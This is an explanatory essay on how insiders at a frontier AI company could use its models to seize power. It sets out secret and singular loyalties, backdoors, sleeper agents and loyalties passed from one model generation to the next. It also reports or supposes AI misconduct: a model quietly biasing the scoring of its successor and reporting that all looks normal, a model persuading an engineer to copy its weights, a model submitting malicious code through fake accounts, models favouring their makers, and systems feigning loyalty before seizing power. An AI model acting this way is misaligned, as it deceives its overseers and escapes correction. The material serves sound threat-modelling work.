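# Insiders who could seize power through a frontier AI company: the actors, their aims and their routes

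## How a frontier AI company is run and what seizing power would mean

A frontier AI company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, develops the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. These companies sell access to their models to the public and to other firms. Their own staff also use the models, sometimes months before any customer can. Researchers have begun to ask whether people inside such a company could use its models to gain power over the company itself, over a government, or over much more. Few people work on this question. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, counts only a few dozen people trying to reduce the risk of AI-driven power concentration of any kind.

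Whether insiders could seize power through a frontier AI company depends on what they control, so it helps to know how the company makes a model and who has to agree along the way. It also depends on what counts as seizing power, since many things that resemble it are ordinary business.

### How a company makes a model

Staff first collect and filter an enormous body of text, computer code and images. The model begins as a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values. In a stage called pre-training, engineers run the data through the network on thousands of chips for weeks or months, while a program keeps adjusting the values so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next. The values at the end of training are the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model. Security staff therefore have to guard the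 weights against colleagues as well as outsiders. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a study from the research group Apollo Research, count twenty companies that have publicly committed to invest in protection against both.

A network fresh from pre-training can continue a text but follows instructions poorly. In post-training, staff give it tasks, have its answers scored, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores come from people, automatic checks and, increasingly, other models. The company describes the behaviour it wants in a document, which Anthropic calls a "constitution" and OpenAI calls a "Model Spec". Staff also add guardrails, the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. The data, code, scoring and computers make up the training pipeline, and a person who can quietly change the scoring can change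 how the finished model behaves.

Frontier AI companies keep "helpful-only" versions of their models for research, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. An insider may therefore be able to get help with tasks that the models available to customers would refuse.

The next stage is internal deployment, which Stix and colleagues define as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public. The whole company may have access, or selected teams, or only the leadership, and Stix and colleagues found almost no public information about which arrangement companies choose. Access can also include the system prompt, an instruction that precedes every user's request. An employee who can write that prompt could tell the model to always act in the employee's interest. As a mild precedent,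 the system prompt of Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, for a time in early 2025 included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

Release is the last step. Customers usually send requests over the internet and get answers, while the weights stay on machines the company controls.

### Who decides

Most of the decisions along this path are small, and many people make them. For example, an engineer picks a filter for the data, and a research lead decides which experiments get computers this week. A few decisions are large and hard to reverse. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), also from Apollo Research, lists approving a costly pre-training run, scaling up experiments, deploying a model inside or outside the company, and weakening the oversight of AI agents (models that carry out long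 tasks on a computer with little supervision). Those decisions still belong to senior people: chief executives, chief scientists, safety and security committees, and the "Responsible Scaling Officers" who answer for a company's safety policy.

The board sits above them. In an ordinary company, it appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it approves the largest spending commitments. Directors do not normally read training code. Job titles also do not determine who has final authority. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) names co-founders Dario Amodei as chief executive and Daniela Amodei as president. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the original filing that the founders will largely run the company through a special class of shares, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust that is supposed to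 oversee it.

Different people mostly have the authority to make decisions and the access to the systems needed to carry them out. A chief executive can order a training run but probably could not carry one out alone, while an engineer can change the code but has no say over the release. Their dependence on each other has worked as an unplanned check.

### How much of the work AI now does

The check weakens as models take over the engineers' work. Anthropic's model, Claude, now writes 90% of its own code, according to the October 2026 filing that the company must publish before it sells shares to the public, a figure highlighted in LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). Writing code is only part of the job, so the share of research and development that Claude leads is a better measure. Pistillo and colleagues put that share at 26% of Anthropic's AI research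 and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. In OpenAI's research organisation, agents put in 5.7 workdays for every human workday.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, looks at how well the agents do. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Time the task would take a person | Done without human help, March 2026 | Done without human help, October 2026 |
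|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The averages combine very different success rates. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves a model to its users. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI says humans are still central to AI development.

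This matters for power because large undertakings used to need many willing people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and 80,000 Hours points out that whoever runs such a workforce has to persuade it that the work is good, or at least acceptable. A workforce of AI agents removes much of that need. Stead and Hobbs write in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that company leaders have also had to rely on a coalition of directors and senior executives, and that AI systems loyal to the leader could replace it.

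Companies have handed less work to AI than the 90% figure suggests. Of the three kinds of work that Pistillo and colleagues track (carrying out tasks, reviewing them and making decisions), companies have handed over decision-making the least. The weak result on serving code also suggests that a small group wanting to run its own copy of a model at scale would still need some engineers. Review is more worrying. Anthropic's automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. If an insider had agents do something improper, the evidence would very likely be checked first by another model, possibly one that the insider helps to run.

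The companies plan to automate more of their research. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing, the core of the company's business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI. Pistillo and colleagues report that frontier companies expect agents to run the whole research process without humans between 2027 and 2028. An estimate of how many accomplices an insider would need to seize power could therefore be out of date within a year or two.

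### Power, power grabs, coups and backsliding

The German sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship will be able "to carry out his own will despite resistance". Stead and Hobbs adapt this, defining power as an actor's ability "to secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others". Because of the word "including", their definition also covers power over people who don't resist, whether because they have been persuaded or because they never learn that there was anything to resist.

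Power in this sense is common, and most of it is harmless. A power grab is a deliberate attempt, successful or not, by one person or a small group to gain power that others cannot lawfully check or take back. The target may be a state, a company or another institution.

A coup is the illegal seizure of control over a state by a small group. Backsliding is the step-by-step removal of checks on a ruler, often by steps that look legal, such as passing a law that narrows what a court may hear, defunding a regulator or postponing an election. 80,000 Hours notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies and that democracies rarely backslide all the way to dictatorship. Much of the debate in the literature is about whether this pattern would hold with advanced AI, since both coups and backsliding have so far needed many people to cooperate.

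Legality alone is a poor test of a power grab. A coup is illegal by definition, but a ruler can greatly weaken a democracy without breaking any law. It is better to ask who could still stop the person seeking power, by what lawful means, and whether they would know there was something to stop.

Stead and Hobbs define the most far-reaching outcome, extreme AI-driven power concentration, by three conditions: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. These conditions are very hard to meet. As 80,000 Hours observes, no single institution today makes all the important decisions, so even a person who seized the world's most powerful government might still have a long way to go.

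### Misconduct, and power that nobody seized

Ordinary corporate misconduct is easy to confuse with a power grab because both are deliberate and often secret. An executive who inflates the accounts or hides a safety failure breaks rules for gain, but the courts, the auditors and the board can still punish him and undo much of what he did once they find out. They often do find out. According to Stix and colleagues, corporate abuse typically needs human intermediaries and leaves a paper trail, whereas a few people with unrestricted access to a very capable model might need no intermediaries and leave much less of a trail. Misconduct begins to become a power grab when its purpose or foreseeable effect is to put the wrongdoer beyond the reach of the people who would correct him.

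Power can also become concentrated in a few people without anyone trying to seize it. Stix and colleagues distinguish an intentional seizure of government power, such as a coup that a small group carries out with AI, from an unintentional one. In the second case, governments come to depend on a company's systems for critical operations, officials get used to asking its models for advice, and whoever controls them gradually gains political power.

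The distinction is sound but can blur over time. In one of the study's scenarios, an executive and a few trusted researchers receive unrestricted access to a next-generation model. They may plan from the start to use it for themselves, or they may slide into doing so through what begins as benign "mission creep", in which case they have the power before they form the intention. The natural place to draw the line is the moment when someone with a lawful right to take the power back tries to do so and the holder uses that power to stop them.

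Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose influence without any coordinated power-seeking. They argue that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought. As AI replaces that labour, the systems stop needing people, and votes and purchases lose some of their influence. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, for instance, has little incentive to represent its citizens. Competition sustains the process because those who resist it fall behind. Power need not end up with a small group of humans, and much of it might pass to AI systems. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long stall would give institutions time to adjust.

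If Kulveit and colleagues are right, stopping every scheming insider would not be enough. The two dangers are also connected, because a society that no longer needs its soldiers, officials and engineers has fewer people whose refusal could stop a power grab.

### Three test cases

A company that wins most of the market by selling better models than its rivals at a lower price has a great deal of power in Weber's sense. This is not a power grab, because competition authorities can break the company up, legislators can tax it and customers can leave. Yet Stead and Hobbs list a very similar case, in which a developer sells its systems widely and captures almost all the economic benefit, among the ways AI could give one actor an outsized advantage. If the company grew so rich that no authority could act against it, power might become extremely concentrated without a power grab.

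In the second case, a chief executive lobbies for a law that favours his company. He is deliberately seeking power, but this is ordinary politics, however unattractive, because the legislature debates the bill in the open and the next legislature can repeal it. That judgement depends on what the law does. A subsidy leaves every check in place, but a statute that ended outside inspection of the company and stripped the courts of jurisdiction over it would be a step of democratic backsliding for the company's benefit, even if it passed by a proper vote. The campaign is also harder to call ordinary politics if the executive has exclusive access to models far stronger than anyone else's and uses them to plan it, since the debate is then open in form only.

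Suppose a chief executive has a few engineers secretly train the company's models to serve him. Researchers call this hidden disposition a secret loyalty. This is a power grab from the day he gives the order. The board has the right to dismiss him but sees no reason to, and if it grew suspicious, it might well use the same models to investigate. It is not yet a coup, because no state has changed hands, but it would become one if the models were later deployed in a ministry or an army and he used them to take control there. He might never try that. He might only want to keep his job, in which case he has seized only the company, and its directors wrongly believe they can remove him.

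## Who counts as an insider and how insiders differ

A list of insiders who could seize power has to include the chief executive, so it needs a wider definition of "insider" than the one security staff use. Security staff look for people who misuse access that someone senior granted them. The chief executive is the most senior person at the company, so they might never notice if he had engineers secretly train its models to serve him.

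### The security definition

*Protect Your Organization from the Inside Out* (2016), a guide for organisations of any size from the US government's National Insider Threat Task Force, defines an insider as anyone with authorised access to an organisation's resources, including its people, buildings, information and networks. The insider threat is the risk that such a person will "use their authorized access, wittingly or unwittingly, to do harm to their organization". *Defining Insider Threats*, a web page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider in almost the same way but adds people who used to have access and people who merely know a lot about the organisation's resources.

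The definition requires authorised access and harm but not bad intent, so an employee who unknowingly holds the door open for a thief counts.

It fits an engineer well. The Task Force describes the case of American Superconductor, a Massachusetts company whose software controlled wind turbines. The company kept the program on a separate server in Europe and gave few people access to it. One of those few, an employee in Austria, stole the source code for the company's largest customer, the Chinese firm Sinovel, which had promised him a job and $1.7 million. He received $20,000. American Superconductor's workforce fell from more than 900 people to about 250 by 2015. An engineer with access to a frontier AI company's model weights could be enticed to steal them in the same way.

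The definition is more awkward for leaks. The 2012 US national policy listed espionage, terrorism and the unauthorised disclosure of secrets together as insider threats. *Insider Threat Policy Equates Leakers, Spies, Terrorists*, a commentary from the Federation of American Scientists, objected to grouping such different acts together. The objection matters here because, under the wording of many such policies, an engineer who told a newspaper about a secret loyalty would be an insider threat, while the chief executive who ordered it might not be.

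### When the insider writes the rules

The definition is hard to apply to a chief executive because he decides what is authorised. If he wants to use an unreleased model with monitoring switched off, he can approve the request himself.

The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) sets out how a US agency should run its insider threat programme. The head of the agency appoints the official in charge, approves the policy, receives the annual report and designates the people who review compliance. This works when the threat is a subordinate, but a head who is the threat would see the evidence early. The Task Force provides some protection against this by sending its own assessors. A private company relies on its board for this check, and the board gets most of its information about the company from the chief executive.

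Even the usual warning signs don't work for a chief executive. The Task Force's 2016 guide lists signs such as showing an interest in projects outside one's own area, making unexplained trips abroad and having unapproved contact with competitors. Chief executives do most of these things as a normal part of their job, and nobody is in a position to object.

The other half of the definition, harm to the organisation, also fits these insiders poorly. A chief executive who used AI to gain control over a government might enrich his company. The people he harmed would be citizens, most of whom have no connection to the company.

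The Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA 2015), a US association of agencies and contractors, defines insider threats to include "acts in contravention of law or policy" that lead to harm. This partly covers chief executives, who can rewrite company policy but not the law. Theft, fraud and an attempted coup would all count, but an act that no statute mentions could still fall outside the definition. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, says in its 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups* that chief executives could demand unrestricted and unmonitored access to the strongest models for ordinary reasons such as productivity or legal liability. It recommends security that is "robust against senior executives", which few insider threat programmes attempt.

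*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) instead defines an insider as "a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways". This definition fits a chief executive better, because he can betray his directors without breaking any access rules. But it makes "insider" an accusation and leaves no word for the many people who could do harm but don't. Martin and Mercer note that the British authority for personnel security used a similar definition until 2023. It now calls everyone with authorised access or knowledge an insider, and keeps "insider threat" for the small minority who pose a heightened risk.

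The newer British usage is the more useful one for studying power grabs, once authority is added to it. An insider is then a person whose position gives them authorised access to, or authority over, a company's models, computers, staff or decisions. Including authority covers directors and executives who may never log in to a training cluster. An insider is not necessarily attempting a power grab. A careless insider can help with one but cannot be the one attempting it, because a power grab is deliberate.

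### Five positions compared

Insiders at a frontier AI company who might attempt a power grab fall into five types: the chief executive, founders acting together, a faction on the board, a small technical team and a lone employee. They differ in formal authority, meaning what they can order others to do, and in hands-on technical access, meaning what they can do to a model or its training pipeline with their own login. They also differ in how many others must take part, which limits who can attempt a plan at all, and in how visible their actions are, which affects how soon somebody might stop them.

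| Insider | Formal authority | Hands-on technical access | Others who must take part | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Very high, until the board dismisses him | Usually little, but he can demand more | Engineers to do the work and security staff to allow it | Looks like ordinary management |
| Founders acting together | Higher still, if they control the shareholders' votes | Varies, since some founders still do research | One another, then the same staff | Formal votes leave a record, private agreements may not |
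| Board faction | Can replace the chief executive if it has a majority | Almost none | Enough directors to win, then managers who obey | Outsiders soon hear of a dismissal |
| Small technical team | Low | Very high | The team and perhaps its reviewers | Computers log the work, but few people can interpret the logs |
| Lone employee | Very low | High but narrow | Often one colleague, who may not know what is going on | Unusual access can stand out |

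These values are typical, but individual companies may differ. For example, a chief executive who used to be a researcher may still have a researcher's permissions, and a company with poor access controls may let one engineer do what should require a team.

The insiders in the table with more authority generally have less technical access, so the main concern is an alliance that has both, such as a chief executive with three or four engineers. Such an alliance is also hard to see, because the engineers' odd behaviour can be innocently explained as something their boss asked for.

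The column on other participants needs careful reading, because a plan to seize power also depends on people who don't actively help. Forethought notes that 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and that ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Both countries had far more soldiers than that, and the coups succeeded because the rest did not intervene. In a company, the plan similarly depends on people such as an engineer who notices a strange training run but does nothing because he assumes that management approved it.

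Companies can deliberately raise the number of people an insider plot needs. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) point out in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* that Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard requires two people to authorise access to the model weights. A lone employee would therefore have to recruit or deceive a second person. The standard is meant to stop what Anthropic calls "basic insiders", and Anthropic does not claim that it stops highly sophisticated ones.

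### How many people can keep a secret

The number of participants matters largely because each of them might talk. Suppose each participant keeps silent throughout the plan with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n of them keep silent is then pⁿ.

With p at 0.95, a group of 5 stays secret with probability 0.95⁵, which is 0.77. A group of 50 stays secret with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or 0.08. The odds fall below even at 14 people. Nobody has measured p for a plot inside an AI company, and the answer for large groups depends heavily on it:

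| Chance that each person keeps silent | Group of 5 | Group of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.005 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.61 |

A secret becomes harder to keep the longer it must last, just as it does when more people know it. If each person has a 0.95 chance of staying silent for a year, five people keeping a secret for three years must stay silent for 15 person-years, and their chance of doing so drops to 0.46.

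The exact figures deserve little weight, mainly because real conspirators do not decide independently whether to talk. A leader picks people he trusts, they may share a belief in the cause, and after the first week each has something to lose by confessing. Suppose there is an even chance that the whole group is committed, so that nobody ever talks, or uneasy, so that each member keeps silent with probability 0.90. Each member's average probability of keeping silent is still 0.95, but a group of 50 now stays secret with probability 0.50, compared with 0.08 under the simple formula, so a large plot among true believers is much less fragile than that formula implies.

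The formula leaves out some factors that make exposure more likely and others that make it less likely. A chief executive may have to sound out 8 engineers to find 5 willing ones, and the 3 who refuse will also know about the plot. A plot can also be discovered without anyone talking, through a log file or an unexplained computing bill. But a person who talks may not be believed, and the Task Force's 2016 guide cites an estimate that close to 75% of insider thefts go unreported or undetected.

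AI can make secrecy more likely by reducing the number of people involved. If agents replaced 45 of the 50 participants and never gave anything away, the chance of secrecy would rise from 0.08 to 0.77, even if the remaining people were no more loyal. Forethought raises this concern when it warns that an AI company could develop autonomous weapons without human workers who might blow the whistle.

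AI agents may not keep quiet, though. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) list whistleblowing among the behaviours seen in experiments with AI models, meaning that a model reported information without telling the people who deployed it. Forethought also allows that existing models might detect and oppose a first attempt to create a secret loyalty. It is unclear how to count agents in the formula. If an AI workforce consists entirely of copies of one system, 45 agents are closer to one participant than to 45, since whatever makes one copy cooperate will probably make the others cooperate. But copies don't behave identically on every task. If there were a 1 in 10,000 chance of an agent reporting the plan on each task, and the tasks were independent, the chance of getting through 10,000 tasks without a report would be about 37%.

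An insider with enough technical access could lower that risk by using a helpful-only model or by making sure no person reads the reports. AI therefore helps most with secrecy when someone in the plot controls both the agents and the monitoring, and a lone employee rarely controls either.

### Hard cases

Some people have access to a frontier AI company without quite belonging to it, and some employees act for somebody else.

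An employee recruited by a foreign state is still an insider. CISA calls this a collusive threat, in which one or more insiders work with an outsider. Martin and Mercer think that insiders directed by a capable outside group, such as a hostile intelligence service, could cause the most harm. Forethought considers it likely that major rival states will have some insiders in each other's leading AI projects, and that a few could accomplish a lot if backed by a national hacking effort and a research programme. Such a person should be classified as a lone employee or a member of a small team, because that describes what they can access and whom they have to deceive. But the foreign state would be the one seizing power, through the insider.

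Contractors also count as insiders if their work gives them access to models, code or the training pipeline. CISA includes contractors, vendors and repair staff with a badge. An engineer at a cloud provider is harder to place, because he works for a different company and may never have met anyone at the AI developer. He should be grouped with lone employees if he can administer the machines that store the weights, since he then has much the same technical access as they do, but not if he only maintains the cooling. He may be harder to catch than an employee, because neither company sees all of his behaviour. The Task Force's 2024 guide tells agencies to decide in advance how they will monitor the network activity of contractors' staff, which suggests that this is often unclear. The cloud provider's chief executive is an outsider, since any threat he made to cut off the computers would rely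 on his leverage as a supplier.

Large investors are normally outside the classification too. CISA's definition would include most major shareholders, because it covers anyone who knows a company's strategy and future plans, but that knowledge doesn't let them train a model or give orders to an engineer. They can press the founders or threaten to sell their shares. They enter the classification, as part of the board factions, when they get a board seat or a contractual right to block decisions.

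Outside evaluators are a newer problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. A Ukrainian news story, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), reports that six people have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. They are insiders by any definition based on access, and a spy among them would be as dangerous as a spy on the risk teams. But they have no formal authority. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that Anthropic could revoke any power METR has over it.

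That criticism seems right about authority, but it understates how much evaluators could hinder a conspiracy. They add six people who might notice something and whom the chief executive did not hire. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, though it can require redactions in narrow categories. Their value depends on whether they decide to speak up or stay silent independently of everyone else, so SE Gyges makes a stronger point in noting that METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

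An employee may also act because an AI persuaded him. Levy and colleagues describe a fictional co-founder and lead security engineer who comes to rely on the company's internal model for emotional support. When he learns that the company will retire the model, he arranges to keep a copy of the weights for himself. A colleague has to approve one of the steps and does so because the co-founder is known for being careful. Months later, the company finds that the model was badly misaligned, meaning its goals were not the ones its developers intended.

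Eight researchers rated this scenario and four others, and they disagreed widely about which carried the most risk. One thought it depended more obviously on persuasion than the other four scenarios did. Another doubted it because an experienced security lead may be among the least likely to treat an AI as a person. There is some precedent for a model attempting this sort of thing. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake accounts to try to get the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, and a bystander spotted the attempt.

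The co-founder is an insider regardless of who persuaded him. Because he acts alone, he belongs with the lone employees, although his reputation gets him further than most of them could. He wants company rather than power over anyone, so he isn't attempting a power grab. If the model had been pursuing power through him, he would resemble the employee working for a foreign state, except that he wouldn't know he was working for the model.

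Finally, the model itself might count as an insider. Pistillo and colleagues argue that it should, at least in government agencies and other high-stakes settings. AI models now have authorised access to classified networks, and experiments have shown that they can take actions such as sabotage and leaking, so both parts of the security definition apply. Yet most existing rules refer to "a person", so programmes designed to catch human insiders may not cover models. Martin and Mercer would change "person" to "entity" in their own definition. In *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, they predict that AI insiders will be harder to find than human ones.

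This is good advice for a security department, because the same monitoring can catch a model that leaks by mistake and one that leaks on purpose. But adding models to a list of people who might seize power would be a mistake. A model secretly loyal to the chief executive is his tool, and counting it as a separate actor would draw attention away from him. A model that seeks power for its own ends is a serious danger, but a different one that dismissing or prosecuting somebody would not remove.

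The two dangers can still occur together. A chief executive might attempt a coup with AI systems that only pretend to be loyal to him. Forethought thinks such a coup could well succeed for a time, until the systems seized power themselves.

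## Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Anyone who wants to seize power through an AI company will usually need more helpers than he can safely recruit. Forethought's report on coups, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways advanced AI could substitute for the missing helpers. With singular loyalty, AI systems openly obey one leader. With secret loyalty, they serve him while appearing to serve everyone. With exclusive access, he is one of the very few people who can use systems far stronger than anyone else's. All three require AI well beyond what existed when the report came out in April 2025. The two kinds of loyalty also matter much more once armies, ministries or the companies themselves have given AI important jobs.

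### Singular loyalty

An AI system has a singular loyalty if it openly obeys one person or a small group above the law and ordinary procedure. For example, everyone at a company might know that its models put the chief executive's orders first.

The danger comes from replacing soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse an order with AI systems that would obey it. Forethought cites the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. A third official carried out the order, but the refusals had already shown the public that something was wrong. An obedient AI system would have carried out the order the first time, without any refusals to alert the public.

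A company could build such a system without anyone planning a power grab. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a leading company trains an AI system to replace its senior engineers and to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but management refuses, arguing that these would harm productivity. The resulting AI workforce will do unethical things as long as they are legal, which might include building a hidden loyalty into the next model. In a military version, officials train combat robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority.

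Even a sincere attempt to make an AI system put the law first could fail. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may disagree about what the law is, and somebody has to decide in advance whom the system should believe. An AI system also tends to have less context than a person in the same job, so a leader could make an illegal order look legal by giving it false reports about recent events.

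To create a singular loyalty, a leader must control the document that describes the model's behaviour and the post-training that enforces it. He also needs the authority to put the model into jobs that people now hold. A chief executive may have all of this inside his own company, but he has much less of it in an army, which will examine the models it buys.

Openness is the main protection, because people can read, dispute and change AI-specific rules. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* suggests that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny might deal with loyalties that a company has written down. Forethought wants these rules to require models to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. It also wants armies to buy from several suppliers, and no single person to direct enough military AI for a coup. These remedies seem weakest inside the companies,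 because outsiders can't object to an internal model's rules if they have never seen them. They are also weaker in a war or a disaster, when leaders can use emergency powers to deploy systems hastily.

### Grok and its owner's opinions

Grok 4, a later model from xAI, is a good test of the concept because it deferred to the company's owner, Elon Musk, apparently without being told to. In *Grok*, a post on his software blog, Willison (2025) asked the model which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanded a one-word answer. The model searched the web for Musk's stance, then searched X for his posts on the subject. Its visible reasoning included the remark that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence", and the model answered "Israel".

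Grok's system prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk. For controversial questions, it called for sources that represented all parties. Willison guessed that Grok had learned that xAI built it and Musk owned xAI, so it turned to Musk's opinion when a user asked for its own. xAI gave much the same explanation four days later. It added a line to the system prompt telling Grok to rely on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025) reports that the company also promised to fix the underlying model.

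The behaviour was inconsistent. Another user saw Grok look up its own earlier statements and answer "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom "you" support, Grok gave a long comparison of the arguments on both sides.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) makes the accidental explanation more believable. In its experiments, models that were told they were another company's model came to prefer that company. This happened even with an invented model called Kingo and its invented maker. The models' preferences among chief executives shifted in the same way, although each executive's fame also mattered.

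Grok borrowed its owner's opinion rather than obeying an order, so its conduct was not a singular loyalty. But it shows that a model may lean towards its owner simply because it has learned who the owner is. An executive who noticed this bias and liked it could leave it in place, and that decision would be much harder to prove than an instruction.

Small biases of this kind seem fairly common. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 differently worded requests. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI played down their own makers' controversies more than other companies', while models from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no clear sign of doing so. xAI's models scored 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean wholly favourable answers about the maker and wholly unfavourable answers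 about the other companies. Grok 4.3 gave one of the most lopsided answers, which the researchers picked out for that reason. It replied "No changes needed" when shown a post about Grok consulting Musk's views and asked how a user should treat xAI as a result.

The results depend on what researchers ask. *Value Leakage* (2026), which used questions about an AI investment bubble and a post about human-level AI, also found that Claude models favoured Anthropic. But it found that OpenAI's models were neutral and Google's Gemini models leaned slightly against Google. Finke and Casper leave open whether any company intended the bias they measured.

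### Secret loyalty

Definitions of a secret loyalty differ on whether it must be intentional. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* reserves the term for a model that someone has intentionally made to advance a specific actor's interests, without disclosing this to the people who operate, audit or use it. This literature calls the actor who benefits the principal. *AIs with Secret Loyalties* leaves intent out of its definition and gives the example of a deployed model that consulted one person's views. The stricter definition is better suited to studying power grabs, because a power grab requires someone to attempt it.

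A secret loyalty differs from a political bias and from a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular cue switches on:

| | Political bias | Backdoor | Secret loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the culprit chooses | A general slant | A cue and a response | Whose interests the model should serve |
| When it shows | In most answers on the subject | When the cue appears | Whenever the model finds an opening, or after a cue |
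| How to look for it | Ask many political questions | Search for the cue | Test for favouritism towards each likely principal |

A chief executive could tamper with his company's model by giving it a bias, a backdoor or a secret loyalty. A biased model would speak well of him. A backdoored model might copy certain files whenever a message contains a certain phrase. A secretly loyal model would not need such a phrase. If a director asked it to review the company's accounts, it might leave out the one payment that would embarrass the chief executive, even though he had never mentioned accounts to anyone.

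Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider bias the least worrying of the three, because ordinary tests find it fairly easily. Backdoors are already feasible. They judge that current models still lack the awareness, intelligence and independence to scheme for somebody over a long period, but that models may soon gain them. There are also intermediate cases, since a loyalty can be active all the time or only in narrow circumstances, and the model may have one fixed way of helping its principal or many.

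Analysts disagree about how hard it would be to plant a broad secret loyalty. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* argues that it probably takes far more training data than a backdoor, since the model has to pursue somebody's interests in situations that the data never covered. A commenter on the post strongly disagreed, arguing that a large model has already been trained on text about most powerful people and organisations, and about many propagandists and disloyal employees, so further training would only have to connect a known pattern of behaviour to a known name. The author agreed that the model would have this knowledge but maintained that a lasting disposition to act on it was harder to instil. The commenter's objection has some force for a famous chief executive, whose interests a model could easily work out, but less for an obscure engineer.

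Whoever plants a secret loyalty must be able to change the data, scoring or code at some stage of training, get past the reviewers, and keep the loyalty hidden in later tests. Forethought believed in 2025 that this would take so much technical work that somebody would notice. It expects automation to change that, because a chief executive could have his own AI researchers do the work.

### How a loyalty could reach the next model

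A company's current model might write much of the training code for its successor, produce practice tasks, score the answers and review the results. If the model is secretly loyal to the chief executive, it could bias the scoring slightly to pass on that loyalty and report that everything looks normal. The successor could then do the same to the next model. After a few generations, the company might sell a model with this loyalty to an army that has no reason to suspect it.

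Compromising the first models would be the hardest step, since honest models and human colleagues might both object. The compromised models would then help with later steps. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* puts the danger point at the stage when AI systems match human experts at AI research.

The loyalty could also fail to pass from one model to the next. If each handover worked with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the loyalty would survive five handovers with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. A very capable model might improve those odds by checking its own work. But engineers who still read the training code would get a new chance to catch the loyalty with every generation.

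Experiments show that one model can pass a preference to another through data that looks harmless. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* describes work by Draganov and colleagues in 2026, who prompted a model to love the United Kingdom and had it answer general questions. They removed every explicit reference to the country from the answers and trained other models on what remained. Those models, including one from a different company, also became more favourable to the United Kingdom. Having a model review the data did not prevent this, even when the reviewing model knew exactly how the attack worked. Fondness for a country is very different from a plan to serve somebody, but the result makes it less likely that reading the training data would be enough to stop a loyalty.

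### What experimenters have planted and found

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models with a backdoor that stayed hidden until a cue appeared. According to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), the backdoors persisted through safety training, and training the models against examples designed to provoke the bad behaviour could teach them to hide it instead of removing it. Later researchers found that fairly simple measurements of a model's internal activity could detect sleeper agents of this type. It remains unclear whether the same measurements would work on a model trained to evade them.

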